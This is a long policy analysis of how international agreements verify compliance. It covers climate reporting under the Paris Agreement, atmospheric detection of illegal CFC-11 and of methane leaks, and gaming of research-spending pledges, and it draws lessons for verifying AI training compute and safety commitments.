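Expert reviewers can find that a report is incomplete, that a government hasn't justified an emission factor, or that two tables are inconsistent, and they recommend improvements. The rules forbid them to make political judgements or to assess whether a country's target or policies are adequate. They also can't question whether a developing country needs the flexibility it claims.

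Reviewers also have limited access to evidence. Philippe (2016), in *Bringing Information Credibility Back Into Transparency*, argues that reviewers without independent data will probably conclude only that a country's figures are internally consistent. He adds that international energy databases don't solve this, because they rely on the same national statistics. He cites the controversy over Chinese coal. In 2015, new official statistics showed that China had burned up to 17% more coal in some years than it had previously reported. Philippe's criticism is too strong for imported fuel, which appears in the exporters' records, but it applies much better to forests and to coal that a country mines and burns itself.

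A separate twelve-member committee deals with compliance. It opens a case when a country fails to file a required report or a new target. If a country files a report that departs from the rules in "significant and persistent" ways, the committee can take this up only with the country's consent. According to UNFCCC's *PAICC17 Meeting Report* (2026), the committee was still discussing in July 2026 how to decide which problems are significant and persistent.

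The committee describes itself as "non-adversarial and non-punitive" in UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026). In July 2026, 12 countries had failed to file a target, a report or both, and had ignored several reminders. The members disagreed about whether to name these countries publicly, as they had in March, and again postponed the decision.

The Paris Agreement requires each country to submit a target and pursue domestic measures with the aim of meeting it, but countries have no legal duty to succeed. The International Court of Justice took a similar view in an advisory opinion of July 2025, though it held that countries must make a serious effort. A country can therefore file every report on time, miss its target and still comply with the agreement.

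### Who has filed

The first Biennial Transparency Reports were due on 31 December 2024. Two months later, 90 parties, all developing countries, had not filed, according to *Assessing the first Biennial Transparency Reports submitted to the UNFCCC* (Pingault and Martius, 2025). The latest figures are in the UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft from the COP31 climate conference in Antalya, Türkiye, that the parties did not adopt.

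| Date | First reports filed | Expert reviews completed | Countries that had answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February 2025 | 105 | Not available | Not available |
| 10 July 2026 | 133 | 84 | 49 |
| 17 November 2026 | 140 | 112 | 80 |

The July total combines two groups that the compliance committee counts separately. A year and a half after the deadline, 105 of the 119 parties that had to meet it had filed everything, and 14 were still missing something. The other 75 parties are the least developed countries and small island states, and 28 of them had filed.

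Second reports are due on 31 December 2026. Colombia, Türkiye and Kazakhstan had already submitted theirs by mid-November, according to *Climate transparency shows progress but global action falls short* (2026), a report by the Pacific news service PINA. Many others have sent the inventory part early. On 20 May 2026, UNFCCC's *Second Biennial Transparency Reports* listed dated inventories from 38 parties, nearly all of them industrialised, but nothing yet from China, India, Brazil or Russia.

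The later stages are slow. By November 2026, 114 of the 194 parties had not yet answered questions about their first reports, and the sessions on the second reports will begin at the end of 2027. The data are also old by the time anyone discusses them. The reports filed by April 2025 contain data only up to 2022, according to UNFCCC's *2025 Synthesis Report of Biennial Transparency Reports* (2025), so a country questioned about one of them in November 2026 was explaining emissions from at least four years earlier. In the five-party example, a delay this long made cooperation much harder to sustain even though detection triggered a response, which Article 13 does not provide for.

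### The United States leaves

The United States, the world's second-largest emitter, filed its first biennial report in December 2024, shortly before President Trump returned to office. It then missed the April 2025 deadline for the annual inventory it owes under the 1992 convention. The Environmental Protection Agency had prepared the inventory, and the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, obtained it through a freedom of information request and published it. In September 2025 the agency proposed to stop requiring most large industrial sites to report their emissions, although parts of the inventory draw on those reports.

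The United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect on 27 January 2026, according to the United Nations' official notice, *United States of America* (2025). The country therefore owes no second biennial report and is not on the list of parties for that round. WRI's *The United States Withdraws from the UNFCCC* (2026) reports that earlier that month Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international organisations and treaties, including the IPCC and the 1992 climate convention (UNFCCC). No other country has announced that it wants to leave the convention, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*.

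Leaving the convention takes a year. A second notice, the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026), gives 27 February 2027 as the date the withdrawal takes effect. Until then the United States must still file annual inventories. Afterwards neither treaty will require it to report emissions. Outsiders will still be able to estimate its carbon dioxide emissions from fuel statistics, as long as those remain public, but they will know less about its farms, forests and gas leaks.

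### Does transparency change what countries do?

In the repeated game, transparency deters free-riding because it lets countries respond to one another's breaches. Reports also give a country's own voters, courts and opposition parties figures to use against a government that breaks its promises. And preparing a report every two years forces a government to employ people who know where its emissions come from.

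The first round offers some support for this. The Center for Global Sustainability's *The Quiet Success of the Paris Agreement Enhanced Transparency Framework*, published in October 2026, calls the round a solid start and treats the 138 reports filed by then as a sign that governments take their duties seriously. Reminders from the compliance committee may have helped. The committee opened 208 cases in 2025 over missing targets and reports, and only about 59 were still pending by August 2026, according to C2ES, an American climate think tank. Some of those governments would have filed eventually even without a reminder, since many were already preparing new targets for the November 2025 climate conference.

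Filing a report is much easier than cutting emissions, however, and the evidence on emissions is weaker. PINA reports that UN climate chief Simon Stiell said 61 countries, with about 66% of the world's 2020 emissions, had made progress towards their targets. But a country with an easy target can make progress while doing very little. Sustainability Online's *Progress on climate policy 'substantially insufficient'* (2026) reports that current pledges would reduce global emissions by only 6% between 2019 and 2035. National plans would deliver at most a third of the cuts needed by 2035, according to a UN Environment Programme report covered in Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C*.

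Supporters of the Paris Agreement can reply that things would have been worse without it. Stiell (2026), in *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery*, credits UN climate cooperation with lowering expected warming from well over 4°C to about 2.6°C, if countries carry out all their current pledges. That would be a very large achievement, but it is hard to know how much of it the agreement caused, and harder still to isolate the effect of reporting. Stiell also notes that more than 90% of new renewable power projects now produce electricity more cheaply than fossil fuels, and a government that builds solar farms because they are cheap would probably do so without filing any reports. Researchers also have no good comparison group, because nearly every country joined the framework at about the same time.

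There are also reasons to doubt that public pressure is strong. The Center for Global Sustainability, despite its favourable verdict, finds that the public stage of review attracted far less attention from governments and campaigners than its designers had hoped. Governments have little reason to fear embarrassment from a meeting that few people follow or a committee that can't agree to name them.

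Philippe, writing soon after the Paris Agreement, argued that self-reporting has historically been too weak to deter free-riding. He proposed a global system of independent measurement, open to every country. This would certainly help with forests and methane. But better data would probably not have prevented the two clearest failures, Canada's exit from Kyoto and the American exit from Paris, because both countries left openly and everyone knew roughly what they were emitting.

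Governments can already identify most free-riders on carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, but they have not agreed on a penalty that would cost a free-rider more than cutting its emissions. Nordhaus proposes a club of countries that puts a tariff on imports from non-members. Good measurement would make such a penalty easier to apply fairly, but three decades of improving inventories have not led governments to adopt one or to cut emissions enough. An AI agreement that relied on reports and reviews alone would probably have the same weakness.

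## Checking emission reports from the air: CFC-11 and methane

Outsiders can check some emission reports without the government's help by measuring gases in the air and estimating how much was released. Scientists used this method to expose illegal emissions of CFC-11, a gas that destroys ozone, and satellite operators now use it to find large methane leaks. It works much less well for carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, the largest contributor to climate change.

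### A banned gas that fell too slowly

Factories used CFC-11 mainly to make insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol required all countries to stop producing it by 2010, and they reported almost no production after 2006. Old foam still held about 1.4 million tonnes of CFC-11, which was leaking out slowly. Scientists expected these leaks to shrink, so that the amount in the air would fall faster each year.

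Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, reported that emissions had risen. In air samples from remote sites around the world, the concentration of CFC-11 fell by about 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only about 1.0 a year from mid-2015 to mid-2017.

These figures give an estimate of emissions in tonnes. Sunlight high in the atmosphere destroys about 2% of the CFC-11 each year, according to the Associated Press (2018). If nobody emitted any, the stock would fall by that amount, so emissions equal the amount destroyed minus the observed fall. The table uses a lifetime of 57.5 years, as Montzka and colleagues do, and counts one part per trillion as about 24,000 tonnes.

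| Tonnes of CFC-11 | 2002–2012 | 2015–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| In the air | 6.0 million | 5.6 million |
| Destroyed each year | 104,000 | 97,000 |
| Observed yearly fall | 51,000 | 24,000 |
| Implied yearly emissions | 53,000 | 73,000 |

Montzka and colleagues estimate with their fuller model that CFC-11 emissions were 54,000 tonnes a year for 2002–2012 and 67,000 for 2014–2016. The estimated increase in annual emissions between the two periods is 13,000 tonnes, with a standard deviation of 5,000.

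Changes in air circulation can make CFC-11 emissions appear to rise by slowing the destruction of the gas, and simulations suggested that this might account for up to half of the apparent rise. But it couldn't account for the whole rise. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the Northern Hemisphere, where most of the gas is emitted, and the Southern Hemisphere had grown by 50%, and in the simulations that difference grew only if emissions did.

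Old foam was another possible source, but it would have had to release CFC-11 twice as fast as it had 15 years earlier to explain the figures. If demolished buildings were the cause, emissions would also have risen first in rich countries, yet US emissions had fallen. The team concluded that somebody was probably making the gas again.

Samples from the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii suggested that the additional CFC-11 was coming from eastern Asia. In autumn, some of the air there comes from eastern Asia and contains industrial gases from the region. After 2012, the samples with more of those gases also had more CFC-11, which had not been true before.

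### Tracing the gas to eastern China

Hawaii is too far from Asia to show which country was responsible. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used stations much closer to the source, at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma. They combined the measurements with models of the weather, in a method called atmospheric inversion:

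1. **Concentration.** The station measures the gas many times, and the scientists subtract the background level found in clean air.
2. **Wind.** A weather model traces each sample's path backwards. It shows how much the concentration would rise for every thousand tonnes that each area emitted in a year.
3. **Inversion.** A computer searches for the emissions that best explain all the measurements together.
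4. **Source estimate.** The result is a figure for each area, with a range of uncertainty.

Suppose there are only two areas, emitting A and B thousand tonnes a year. On Monday, the wind blows mostly from the first, so each thousand tonnes from there adds 0.8 parts per trillion at the station, and each thousand from the second adds 0.1. On Tuesday, the figures are 0.2 and 0.6. If the station measures 8.5 above background on Monday and 5 on Tuesday, then

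0.8A + 0.1B = 8.5 and 0.2A + 0.6B = 5,

so A is 10 and B is 5. The station has separated two sources that it can't see, because the wind changed.

Real inversions cover many areas, and both the measurements and the wind data contain errors. Scientists therefore start with a guess for each area and adjust it to fit the measurements. If the wind rarely blows from an area to a station, the estimate for that area stays close to the guess.

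Rigby and colleagues found that eastern China emitted about 7,000 (± 3,000) tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. This increase made up at least 40–60% of the global rise, and most of it came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Nobody has located the rest of the global rise, partly because few monitoring stations are close enough to other possible sources.

The likely reason was illegal use of CFC-11 by Chinese foam makers. Investigators on the ground from the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, had already documented that this was widespread, according to the EIA's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*. One factory owner in Shandong said CFC-11 was cheaper than the substitutes, according to BusinessGreen's *Mysterious emissions of banned greenhouse gas traced to Chinese factories*.

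### After the discovery

China inspected factories in 2018 and 2019 and announced stricter enforcement. Global CFC-11 emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes (standard deviation 6,000) between 2018 and 2019, to about 52,000 tonnes, roughly the level before the rise. Emissions from eastern China fell to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, about 10,000 tonnes below their 2014–2017 average.

The CFC-11 case is probably the best example of outsiders detecting a breach of an environmental treaty and the breach then stopping. But exposure may not be the only reason it stopped. Emissions of two related chemicals in eastern China fell a year or two before those of CFC-11, which suggests that CFC-11 production was already declining in 2017–2018, possibly before Montzka and colleagues published their findings in May 2018.

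The check was also slow and incomplete. About five years passed between the start of the rise and its publication. In the five-party example, a delay that long raises the needed detection probability from 0.11 to about 0.69. The stations also measure only gas that escapes, and most of the illegal CFC-11 probably went into foam. The gas in foam will go on leaking for decades, and estimates of how much was still there at the start of 2020 range from 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes.

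The related case of HFC-23 has gone less well. This powerful greenhouse gas is a by-product of making a refrigerant, and factories can destroy it in incinerators. Global emissions in 2023 were five times what countries reported, according to EHN's *China’s chemical plants release dangerous greenhouse gas far above reported levels*. Eastern China alone emitted about 4,700 tonnes more than the 900 tonnes reported for the whole country. China has incinerators, some installed with UN help. But the treaty requires destruction only "to the extent practicable", so a government can still argue that it has complied when its factories emit the gas. There was much less room for argument over CFC-11 because no production was lawful.

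### Finding methane with sunlight

Satellites find methane by measuring sunlight that has passed through the air and reflected off the ground back to space. Methane absorbs certain infrared wavelengths, so if these are unusually faint compared with neighbouring wavelengths, there is extra methane along the path. Repeating the measurement for each small patch of ground produces a picture of the plume.

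The picture shows how much gas is in the air, but the operators need the wind speed to work out how fast it is escaping. Suppose a plume 2 kilometres long contains 500 kilograms of extra methane, and the wind blows at 3 metres a second. Air takes about 11 minutes to travel the length of the plume, so the source released 500 kilograms in 11 minutes, or about 2.7 tonnes an hour. The wind speed usually comes from a weather model, and if it is 30% too high, the emission estimate will also be 30% too high.

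Each instrument has a detection limit, the smallest leak it can reliably find. The European instrument TROPOMI covers almost the whole world every day but usually picks out only leaks of several tonnes an hour. GHGSat's commercial satellites can find leaks of roughly 100 to 200 kilograms an hour, but only at sites where their operators have pointed them. Clouds, water and dark ground make both less sensitive. Within these limits, the measurements seem good. *Satellites accurately detect methane emissions in large-scale test* (Heath, 2026) reports that satellites did well in a recent trial.

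The limits matter a great deal for national totals. In the earlier example of 1,000 gas sites, the ten worst each leaked 500 tonnes a year, or only 57 kilograms an hour. If those leaks were steady, even GHGSat would probably miss them, and inspectors would need aircraft. If each site instead leaked ten times as fast for a tenth of the time, a satellite could detect the leak, but each pass would have only a one-in-ten chance of happening during it. Ten cloud-free passes at random times would have about a 65% chance of catching a given site leaking.

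MethaneSAT, a satellite built for the Environmental Defense Fund, was supposed to help with this. It could measure total emissions from a whole oil and gas region, including the many leaks too small to see one by one. It went into orbit in March 2024, but its operators lost contact on 20 June 2025 and found that it had lost power. Its failure removed a source of regional totals, which are more useful for checking an inventory than alerts about individual large leaks. Governments continued to receive those alerts, which come from other satellites.

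Scientists can also estimate a country's total by inversion, using satellite measurements in place of samples from stations. One such analysis, of data from 2018 to 2020, put the world's methane emissions from oil and gas about 30% above the total in national reports, mainly because a few large emitters, including the United States and Russia, had reported too little. The Salata Institute's *An audit from orbit* (2026) likewise describes satellite data suggesting that some countries miscount their methane. These differences don't prove dishonesty, since standard emission factors can miss large leaks. Inversions also can't easily separate a gas field's emissions from those of cattle or wetlands in the same area.

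### Alerts and replies

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) runs the Methane Alert and Response System, which uses satellite data to notify governments and companies of large leaks. Most recipients don't reply. The figures below come from UNEP (2026), Energi Media's *Fossils’ response to methane leaks improves too slowly* and EcoPortal's *El PNUMA anuncia en la COP31 el bloqueo de 46 grandes fuentes* (2026).

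| Date | Alerts since launch | Share with a response | Verified reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | About 1,200 | 1% | 6 |
| October 2025 | Over 3,500 | 12% | 25 |
| June 2026 | Over 5,000 | 13% | Over 40 |
| November 2026 | Not available | Not available | 46 |

A response means only that somebody investigated the alert and sent information back to UNEP, so the share of leaks repaired may be even lower. But dividing 46 reductions by 5,000 alerts would understate that share, because one leak can trigger many alerts.

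An alert led Algeria to fix a leak that had lasted for decades. EcoPortal reports that five reductions confirmed since June, in Canada, Iraq, Kazakhstan and Mexico, eliminated about 125,000 tonnes of methane, equivalent to the yearly emissions of almost 2.5 million cars. EcoPortal and Sustainability Online's *Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (2026) both put the equivalent for all 46 reductions at 26 million cars. These comparisons appear to count methane's warming over 20 years. Using 100 years, as the Paris rules do, would reduce the number of cars to about a third.

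The low response rate is surprising because many repairs cost little or nothing. Inger Andersen, the head of UNEP, argues that with such good data, inaction is now "a choice". That is probably true of many large oil companies, but New Energy World reports that low rates don't necessarily mean indifference, and that some countries face technical barriers. Poverty can't be the whole explanation, because Yemen, one of the world's poorest countries, was responding to nearly all of its alerts in 2025. Ten countries already respond to at least 80% of alerts, and UNEP wants every country to reach that level by 2030.

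The country with the leak investigates itself and faces no penalty if it ignores the alert, so this kind of response differs from the one that deters free-riding in the repeated game. UNEP also encourages companies to measure their own emissions. By November 2026, 164 companies that produce about 43% of the world's oil and gas had joined its voluntary reporting partnership, according to EcoPortal.

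### Why carbon dioxide is harder

A methane leak stands out because the air normally contains so little methane. In a wind of 5 metres a second, a leak of 10 tonnes an hour increases the amount of methane in the air overhead by about 10% where its plume is 500 metres wide. A large coal power station might emit 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or over 1,100 tonnes an hour. In the same wind, its plume would increase the amount of carbon dioxide overhead by only about 2% at that width, and by about 0.2% at a width of 5 kilometres.

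Power stations are easier to measure than the rest of a country's fossil emissions, which include those of millions of cars and boilers whose faint plumes merge. Plants and soils also absorb and release more than ten times as much carbon dioxide each year as people emit by burning fossil fuels. A monitoring station downwind of a country measures the combined effect, so a rise in concentration may come from more driving or from a dry summer that slowed tree growth.

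Living things contain a little radioactive carbon-14, but in coal, oil and gas it decayed away long ago. Adding fossil carbon dioxide to the air thus lowers the proportion of carbon-14. Laboratories can measure this accurately, but they need physical samples, which are too expensive to collect everywhere. Nuclear power stations also release some carbon-14, which can hide part of the drop.

New satellites are designed to measure a different marker, nitrogen dioxide. Burning fuel at high temperatures produces this gas, which breaks down within hours, so a plume of it points to a recent fire, engine or power station rather than to vegetation. Japan's GOSAT-GW, launched in June 2025, measures it along with carbon dioxide and methane. Europe's CO2M satellites, due to launch from 2027, will measure the same gases over strips about 250 kilometres wide. These satellites should improve estimates for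 large power stations and cities. For a whole country, an inversion will still have to separate fossil emissions from those of plants and soils, and it may not be accurate enough to check a promised cut of a few per cent.

Fuel and trade records already limit how much fossil carbon dioxide a country can hide, so air measurements help most with methane and industrial gases, which are poorly documented.

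### What outside checking depends on, and whether AI has it

The stations in South Korea and Japan could detect Chinese emissions because the countries share the same air. AI developers don't release anything comparable into a shared medium. Outsiders can find a large data centre in satellite images because it uses a lot of power and gives off heat, but they can't see what the chips are computing.

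Outsiders also have to recognise what they detect. CFC-11 has no natural source, and methane absorbs a distinctive set of wavelengths. But a data centre looks the same whether its chips are training a more dangerous model, testing an existing one for dangers or answering customers' questions. Training can cause characteristic swings in power demand as thousands of chips start and stop together. An inspector would need a meter on the supply to see these swings, and the operator could smooth them out with batteries.

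Researchers could sample air in South Korea without China's consent, and satellites can pass over any country. The nearest equivalent for AI is testing a model that is already on sale, which outsiders can do without the developer's cooperation unless it closes their accounts. They need access from the developer to test an unreleased model or find out how thoroughly the developer tested it, and the developer can refuse unless a government compels it to grant that access.

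The evidence also has to last until somebody looks. CFC-11 stays in the air for about 50 years, so scientists could measure the effect of a release long afterwards. A methane plume disperses within hours, so detecting one from space depends heavily on when a satellite passes over. A forbidden AI training run produces a model that may last for years, and other parties might notice its abilities if the developer used it openly. But unlike a factory, which can't take its CFC-11 back out of the air, the developer can keep the model secret and delete the records of its training.

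Skipped safety work is even harder to detect because it produces nothing comparable to the gas that a factory releases when it breaks the Montreal Protocol. To show that a developer left out a test, outsiders would usually need the developer's own records or a source inside the company.

An AI agreement could still copy one feature of the CFC-11 case, the outright ban. If it prohibited training runs above a certain size, inspectors would only have to show that such a run had taken place, without judging whether the developer had been careful enough. They would need a substitute for the air samples, most likely a record of where the chips are and how they have been used.

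## Climate effort that is hard to count: pledges of clean-energy research

Climate policy also includes effort that nobody can count in tonnes of emissions, such as clean-energy research. Deep cuts in emissions depend on cheaper clean technology, but governments can free-ride by using the results of one another's research without paying for them. Their main attempt to prevent this was a funding pledge.

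### The pledge to double spending

Twenty governments launched Mission Innovation at the Paris climate conference in November 2015, and others joined later. According to the launch statement, each would "seek to double" its public spending on clean-energy research and development over five years. Mission Innovation (2016) put their combined spending at about $15 billion a year and aimed for about $30 billion by 2021. The pledge was voluntary, as Hannon (2016) points out in *Mission Impossible*, and "clean energy" covered almost everything except burning fossil fuels without capturing the carbon. Research into burning them more efficiently also counted.

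Each member chose its own baseline, the starting figure that it promised to double. The choices, which Mission Innovation (2019) published, differed widely:

- Australia counted research and development but left out demonstration projects, which test a technology at a realistic scale.
- Austria counted only its "flagship" projects, worth €16 million a year.
- Brazil counted part of its general research on electricity, in proportion to the share of its electricity that came from renewable sources. Most of that is hydropower, so a wet year could raise its research figure.
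- China included 9.1 billion yuan of coal research in a baseline of 25 billion. Three years later its total had risen by 17 billion yuan, and coal accounted for 45% of the rise. Some of this research may have reduced emissions, but the figures don't show how much.

Austria's choice made the target easy to meet. The amount it counted nearly doubled in the first year, from €16 million to €30.4 million. But its whole public budget for clean-energy research rose by only 13% between 2015 and 2020, according to ITIF's *Mission Innovation, Phase 2* (2023). ITIF, an American think tank that had campaigned for the doubling goal, relies mostly on data from the International Energy Agency (IEA).

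### What the members spent

Mission Innovation reports that by 2020 its members were spending $5.8 billion a year more on clean-energy research than when the initiative began. That is less than 40% of the increase planned in 2016. Mission Innovation names six countries among those that doubled their spending, but in ITIF's figures only the United Kingdom did.

| Country that doubled, according to Mission Innovation | Spending in 2015 ($ million) | Spending in 2020 ($ million) | Change in ITIF's figures |
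|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 652 | 1,390 | +113% |
| Canada | 583 | 907 | +56% |
| Netherlands | 265 | 409 | +54% |
| Japan | 2,874 | 3,311 | +15% |
| Norway | 300 | 297 | −1% |
| Chile | 13 | 6 | −52% |

Both accounts could be accurate, because Mission Innovation counted only the programmes that each member had chosen to include.

ITIF's headline figure of a 16% rise is an unweighted average across all the countries it tracked, so Chile's $13 million counts as much as the United States' $6.9 billion. Total spending in ITIF's table rose by 27%, still far short of doubling. The table leaves out China, India and three other members that gave the IEA no data, so outsiders couldn't use it to check China's large reported increase.

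A target based on percentage increases is also a poor test of who is free-riding. The UK, the only country to double its spending, raised it from 0.022% of GDP to 0.049%. Finland cut its spending from 0.137% to 0.076%, but was still contributing more for its size than the UK. Hannon raised this problem in 2016, asking whether members would keep the pledge when others were spending a much smaller share of their wealth.

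### Why spending is a weak measure

A government can raise its reported spending by relabelling existing spending. Suppose it spends 100 million a year on energy research, declares a baseline of 50 million, and five years later counts all 100 million. Its reported spending has doubled, though it spends no more than before. ClearPath, an American clean-energy advocacy group, says that some baselines were significantly lower than actual spending, which allowed "a certain amount of gaming".

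Even a real increase may have nothing to do with the pledge. The Trump administration withdrew the American pledge, but Congress rejected the administration's proposed cuts and raised the Department of Energy's research budget by 12% in 2018, according to ITIF (2018). In ITIF's later table, the United States accounts for 43% of the total increase between 2015 and 2020. Part of that may come from a change in the data source, because the country stopped reporting to the IEA after 2015. The pledge probably had more effect in Canada, whose 2017 budget cited it when proposing new spending.

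Nor is there a fixed link between money and results. Research can fail, and if budgets grow faster than the number of trained scientists, some of the money goes into higher salaries. It can also serve another purpose. Hannon notes that many of the same countries doubled their clean-energy research once before, between 1976 and 1980, but that they tripled spending on fossil fuels in the same period because they wanted to depend less on imported oil. (A laboratory's pledge to give safety research a share of its compute raises similar problems.)

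In 2021 the members began a second phase and dropped the doubling goal. Under Mission Innovation's terms, they now publish national plans, attend an annual meeting and take part in at least one joint project. Anyone can check whether a country has done these things, but it could do all of them while cutting its research budget. ITIF would instead require members to raise research spending at least twice as fast as GDP until that spending reaches 0.1% of GDP, and would exclude those that refuse. That would remove the baseline problem in the long run, though governments could still relabel other spending as clean-energy research.

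### The hold-up problem

A pledge to double research spending can also discourage that spending before the pledge begins, because a country with a higher baseline has to spend more afterwards. Economists have found a similar effect in emissions treaties and call it the hold-up problem. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) reviews models of it, including one Harstad published in 2012. In these models, a treaty can fix each country's emissions but not its investment in green technology, because outsiders can't verify that investment well enough. Real climate treaties have left out investment too.

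Suppose two countries negotiate emission caps, and the fair bargain gives each 80 units of energy. Country A has already built wind and solar plants that supply 30 units, while country B's supply only 10. The treaty therefore allows A to get 50 units from fossil fuels and B to get 70. If A had built only as much as B, it could also have had 70. A's extra plants give it no more energy, and their only benefit is a cooler planet, which every country shares. Expecting this, A builds less before the talks. With ten equal countries, each invests only a tenth of what would be best for the group.

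There is little evidence that this happens in practice, but Harstad cites one suggestive case. During European climate talks in 2008, *The New York Times* reported that leaders seeking concessions said countries like Denmark had a built-in advantage because they already relied more on renewable energy.

Short treaties can leave every country worse off than no treaty. If countries expect negotiated cuts to limit the damage from warming, each has less reason to invest beforehand, and the harm from lower investment may outweigh the benefit of the cuts.

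Harstad's main remedy is to fix the caps for a long time. A country can then build a wind farm and use all the power it produces without facing a lower cap the next year. Tight caps also make energy scarce, so investing is worthwhile. In the model, countries then invest the right amount even though nobody measures it. The hold-up problem returns as the treaty nears its end, and Harstad would tighten the caps to compensate. But very long treaties are risky, because nobody knows what the caps should be decades from now.

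This remedy suits wind farms better than research because it assumes that one country's investment doesn't directly improve another's technology. Research results often spread between countries. When they do, countries invest too little even under a long treaty, and the caps have to be tighter still.

### When counting investment shrinks the coalition

Battaglini and Harstad (2016) show in *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* that a treaty covering investment as well as emissions can be worse than one that leaves investment out, because fewer countries may join.

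The usual model, without investment, limits coalitions to three countries, much as Nordhaus's does. Suppose each unit of emissions a country cuts is worth c to every other country. Cutting x units more than it would alone costs the country bx²/2, net of its own benefit. A coalition of m countries does best if each makes extra cuts of (m − 1)c/b. If one leaves, it makes no extra cuts, and the rest reduce theirs to (m − 2)c/b each. In units of c²/b, a member gains (m − 1)²/2 and a country that leaves gains (m − 1)(m − 2).

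| Members | Gain from staying | Gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 10 | 40.5 | 72 |

If a treaty has four or more members, each would rather leave. Harstad's lecture notes on the model, *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, show that the limit is still three members if the treaty also fixes investment.

If the treaty can't set investment levels, a country loses more by staying out. Suppose one expected member fails to join. The others can sign a permanent treaty without it, or sign a short one and wait for it to join the next talks. Under a short treaty, new talks are close, so the hold-up problem leads them to invest very little. They then emit more, and the absent country suffers from the extra warming. The country anticipates this, so it joins. The coalition then signs a long treaty, and the low investment never happens.

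The size of the coalition depends on δ, the weight on the next period, and on x, which now stands for the cost of green technology relative to the cost of using less energy. A coalition of more than three is stable if it meets two conditions:

m ≤ 3 + 2δ/(x − δ), and

m ≤ 1 + 1/(1 − √((x + δ)/(x + 1))).

The first condition ensures that a country would rather join than stay out, and it matters only when x is greater than δ. The second ensures that the others would rather wait for that country than go ahead without it. The limits below are for δ = 0.9 and a world with enough countries.

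| Relative cost of technology, x | Largest stable coalition |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 |
| 0.95 | 39 |
| 1 | 21 |
| 1.5 | 6 |
| 5 | 3 |

The threat of losing investment is weak when technology is very expensive, because countries rely little on investment anyway. When technology is very cheap, a period of low investment hurts the remaining members so much that they won't wait for a missing country unless the coalition is fairly small.

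Harstad therefore concludes that closely monitoring green investment may be counterproductive. At x = 1, a treaty that could cover a tenth of all green investment would reduce the largest stable coalition from 21 countries to 8, and one that could cover half would bring it back to three. But the effect depends on the cost of technology. At x = 0.5, covering about a quarter of investment raises the largest stable coalition from 30 to 39, because waiting for an absent country becomes less costly.

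### What the result assumes

For a large coalition to form, members must be free to choose the treaty's length after they see who has joined. If the length is fixed, the coalition is again limited to three countries. Members must also expect the absent country to come back soon, and everyone must keep to the caps after signing, which Canada did not do under Kyoto. Even then, a large coalition is possible but not guaranteed, because a coalition of two or three is also stable in the model and countries could get stuck at that size.

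The delay between investing in clean energy and getting it also matters. Eichner and Kollenbach (2023) add a technology that countries can build quickly, and find that countries don't underinvest in it before new talks. If this technology is cheap enough, the threat of low investment stops working and large coalitions become unstable. This is a serious objection now that solar panels are cheap and quick to install. Harstad's 2024 survey also reports that differences between countries often reduce participation, and that other formulas for costs and benefits can allow coalitions of more than three members even without the hold-up problem.

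The model gives less support than it might seem to for an AI treaty that limits training compute, which is easier to count, and leaves safety research unregulated. A cap on emissions encourages investment in clean energy because clean energy makes the cap easier to meet. A cap on compute would encourage research into more efficient algorithms for the same reason, but these would let developers build more dangerous models within the cap. The model also leaves out rivalry between states. A state that stayed out of an AI treaty might benefit from the others' delay, because it could use the time to get ahead of them.

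### Standards that inspectors can see

The economist Scott Barrett has suggested writing treaties about the technology itself as another way to deal with effort that nobody can observe. His best-known example is oil pollution from ships. Tankers used to fill their empty cargo tanks with seawater for the return voyage and then pump the oily water into the sea. A 1954 treaty restricted these discharges, but inspectors could rarely catch a ship far from shore. A later treaty, MARPOL, required large new tankers to carry the seawater in separate tanks.

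An inspector in port can see whether a ship has separate tanks, and the port can turn away a ship without them. As more countries enforced the rule, a tanker without separate tanks could visit fewer ports and was worth less. Each country that joined therefore gave shipowners elsewhere a stronger reason to comply rather than to free-ride.

Barrett recognised that standards have drawbacks. Separate tanks were more expensive than some other ways of reducing the pollution, and a treaty that names a technology may discourage better ones. Standards also work only if adoption in one country makes adoption elsewhere more attractive. Electric cars may meet this condition, because carmakers and charging networks benefit from a large common market. Capturing carbon at power stations mostly doesn't, because a coal plant without the equipment runs just as well when plants in other countries have it.

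An AI treaty could similarly require a particular safeguard in every model on sale. Regulators could test for it without knowing how much the developer had spent on safety, and a country or bloc with a large market could refuse models that lacked it. The requirement would do little about models that developers use only internally, or about dangers for which nobody has yet invented a safeguard.

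## Training compute as a reporting threshold in law

The European Union, California and New York use training compute, the number of operations it takes to train a model, to decide which AI developers must report on the most serious risks. A February 2026 proposal would make developers buy permits for this compute, much as European power stations buy permits to emit carbon dioxide.

### Estimating the size of a training run

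A developer can estimate training compute from the design of the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training data. Predicting one token takes 2 operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about 4 more operations per parameter.

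The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The other method starts from the chips:

training compute ≈ chip-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × utilisation.

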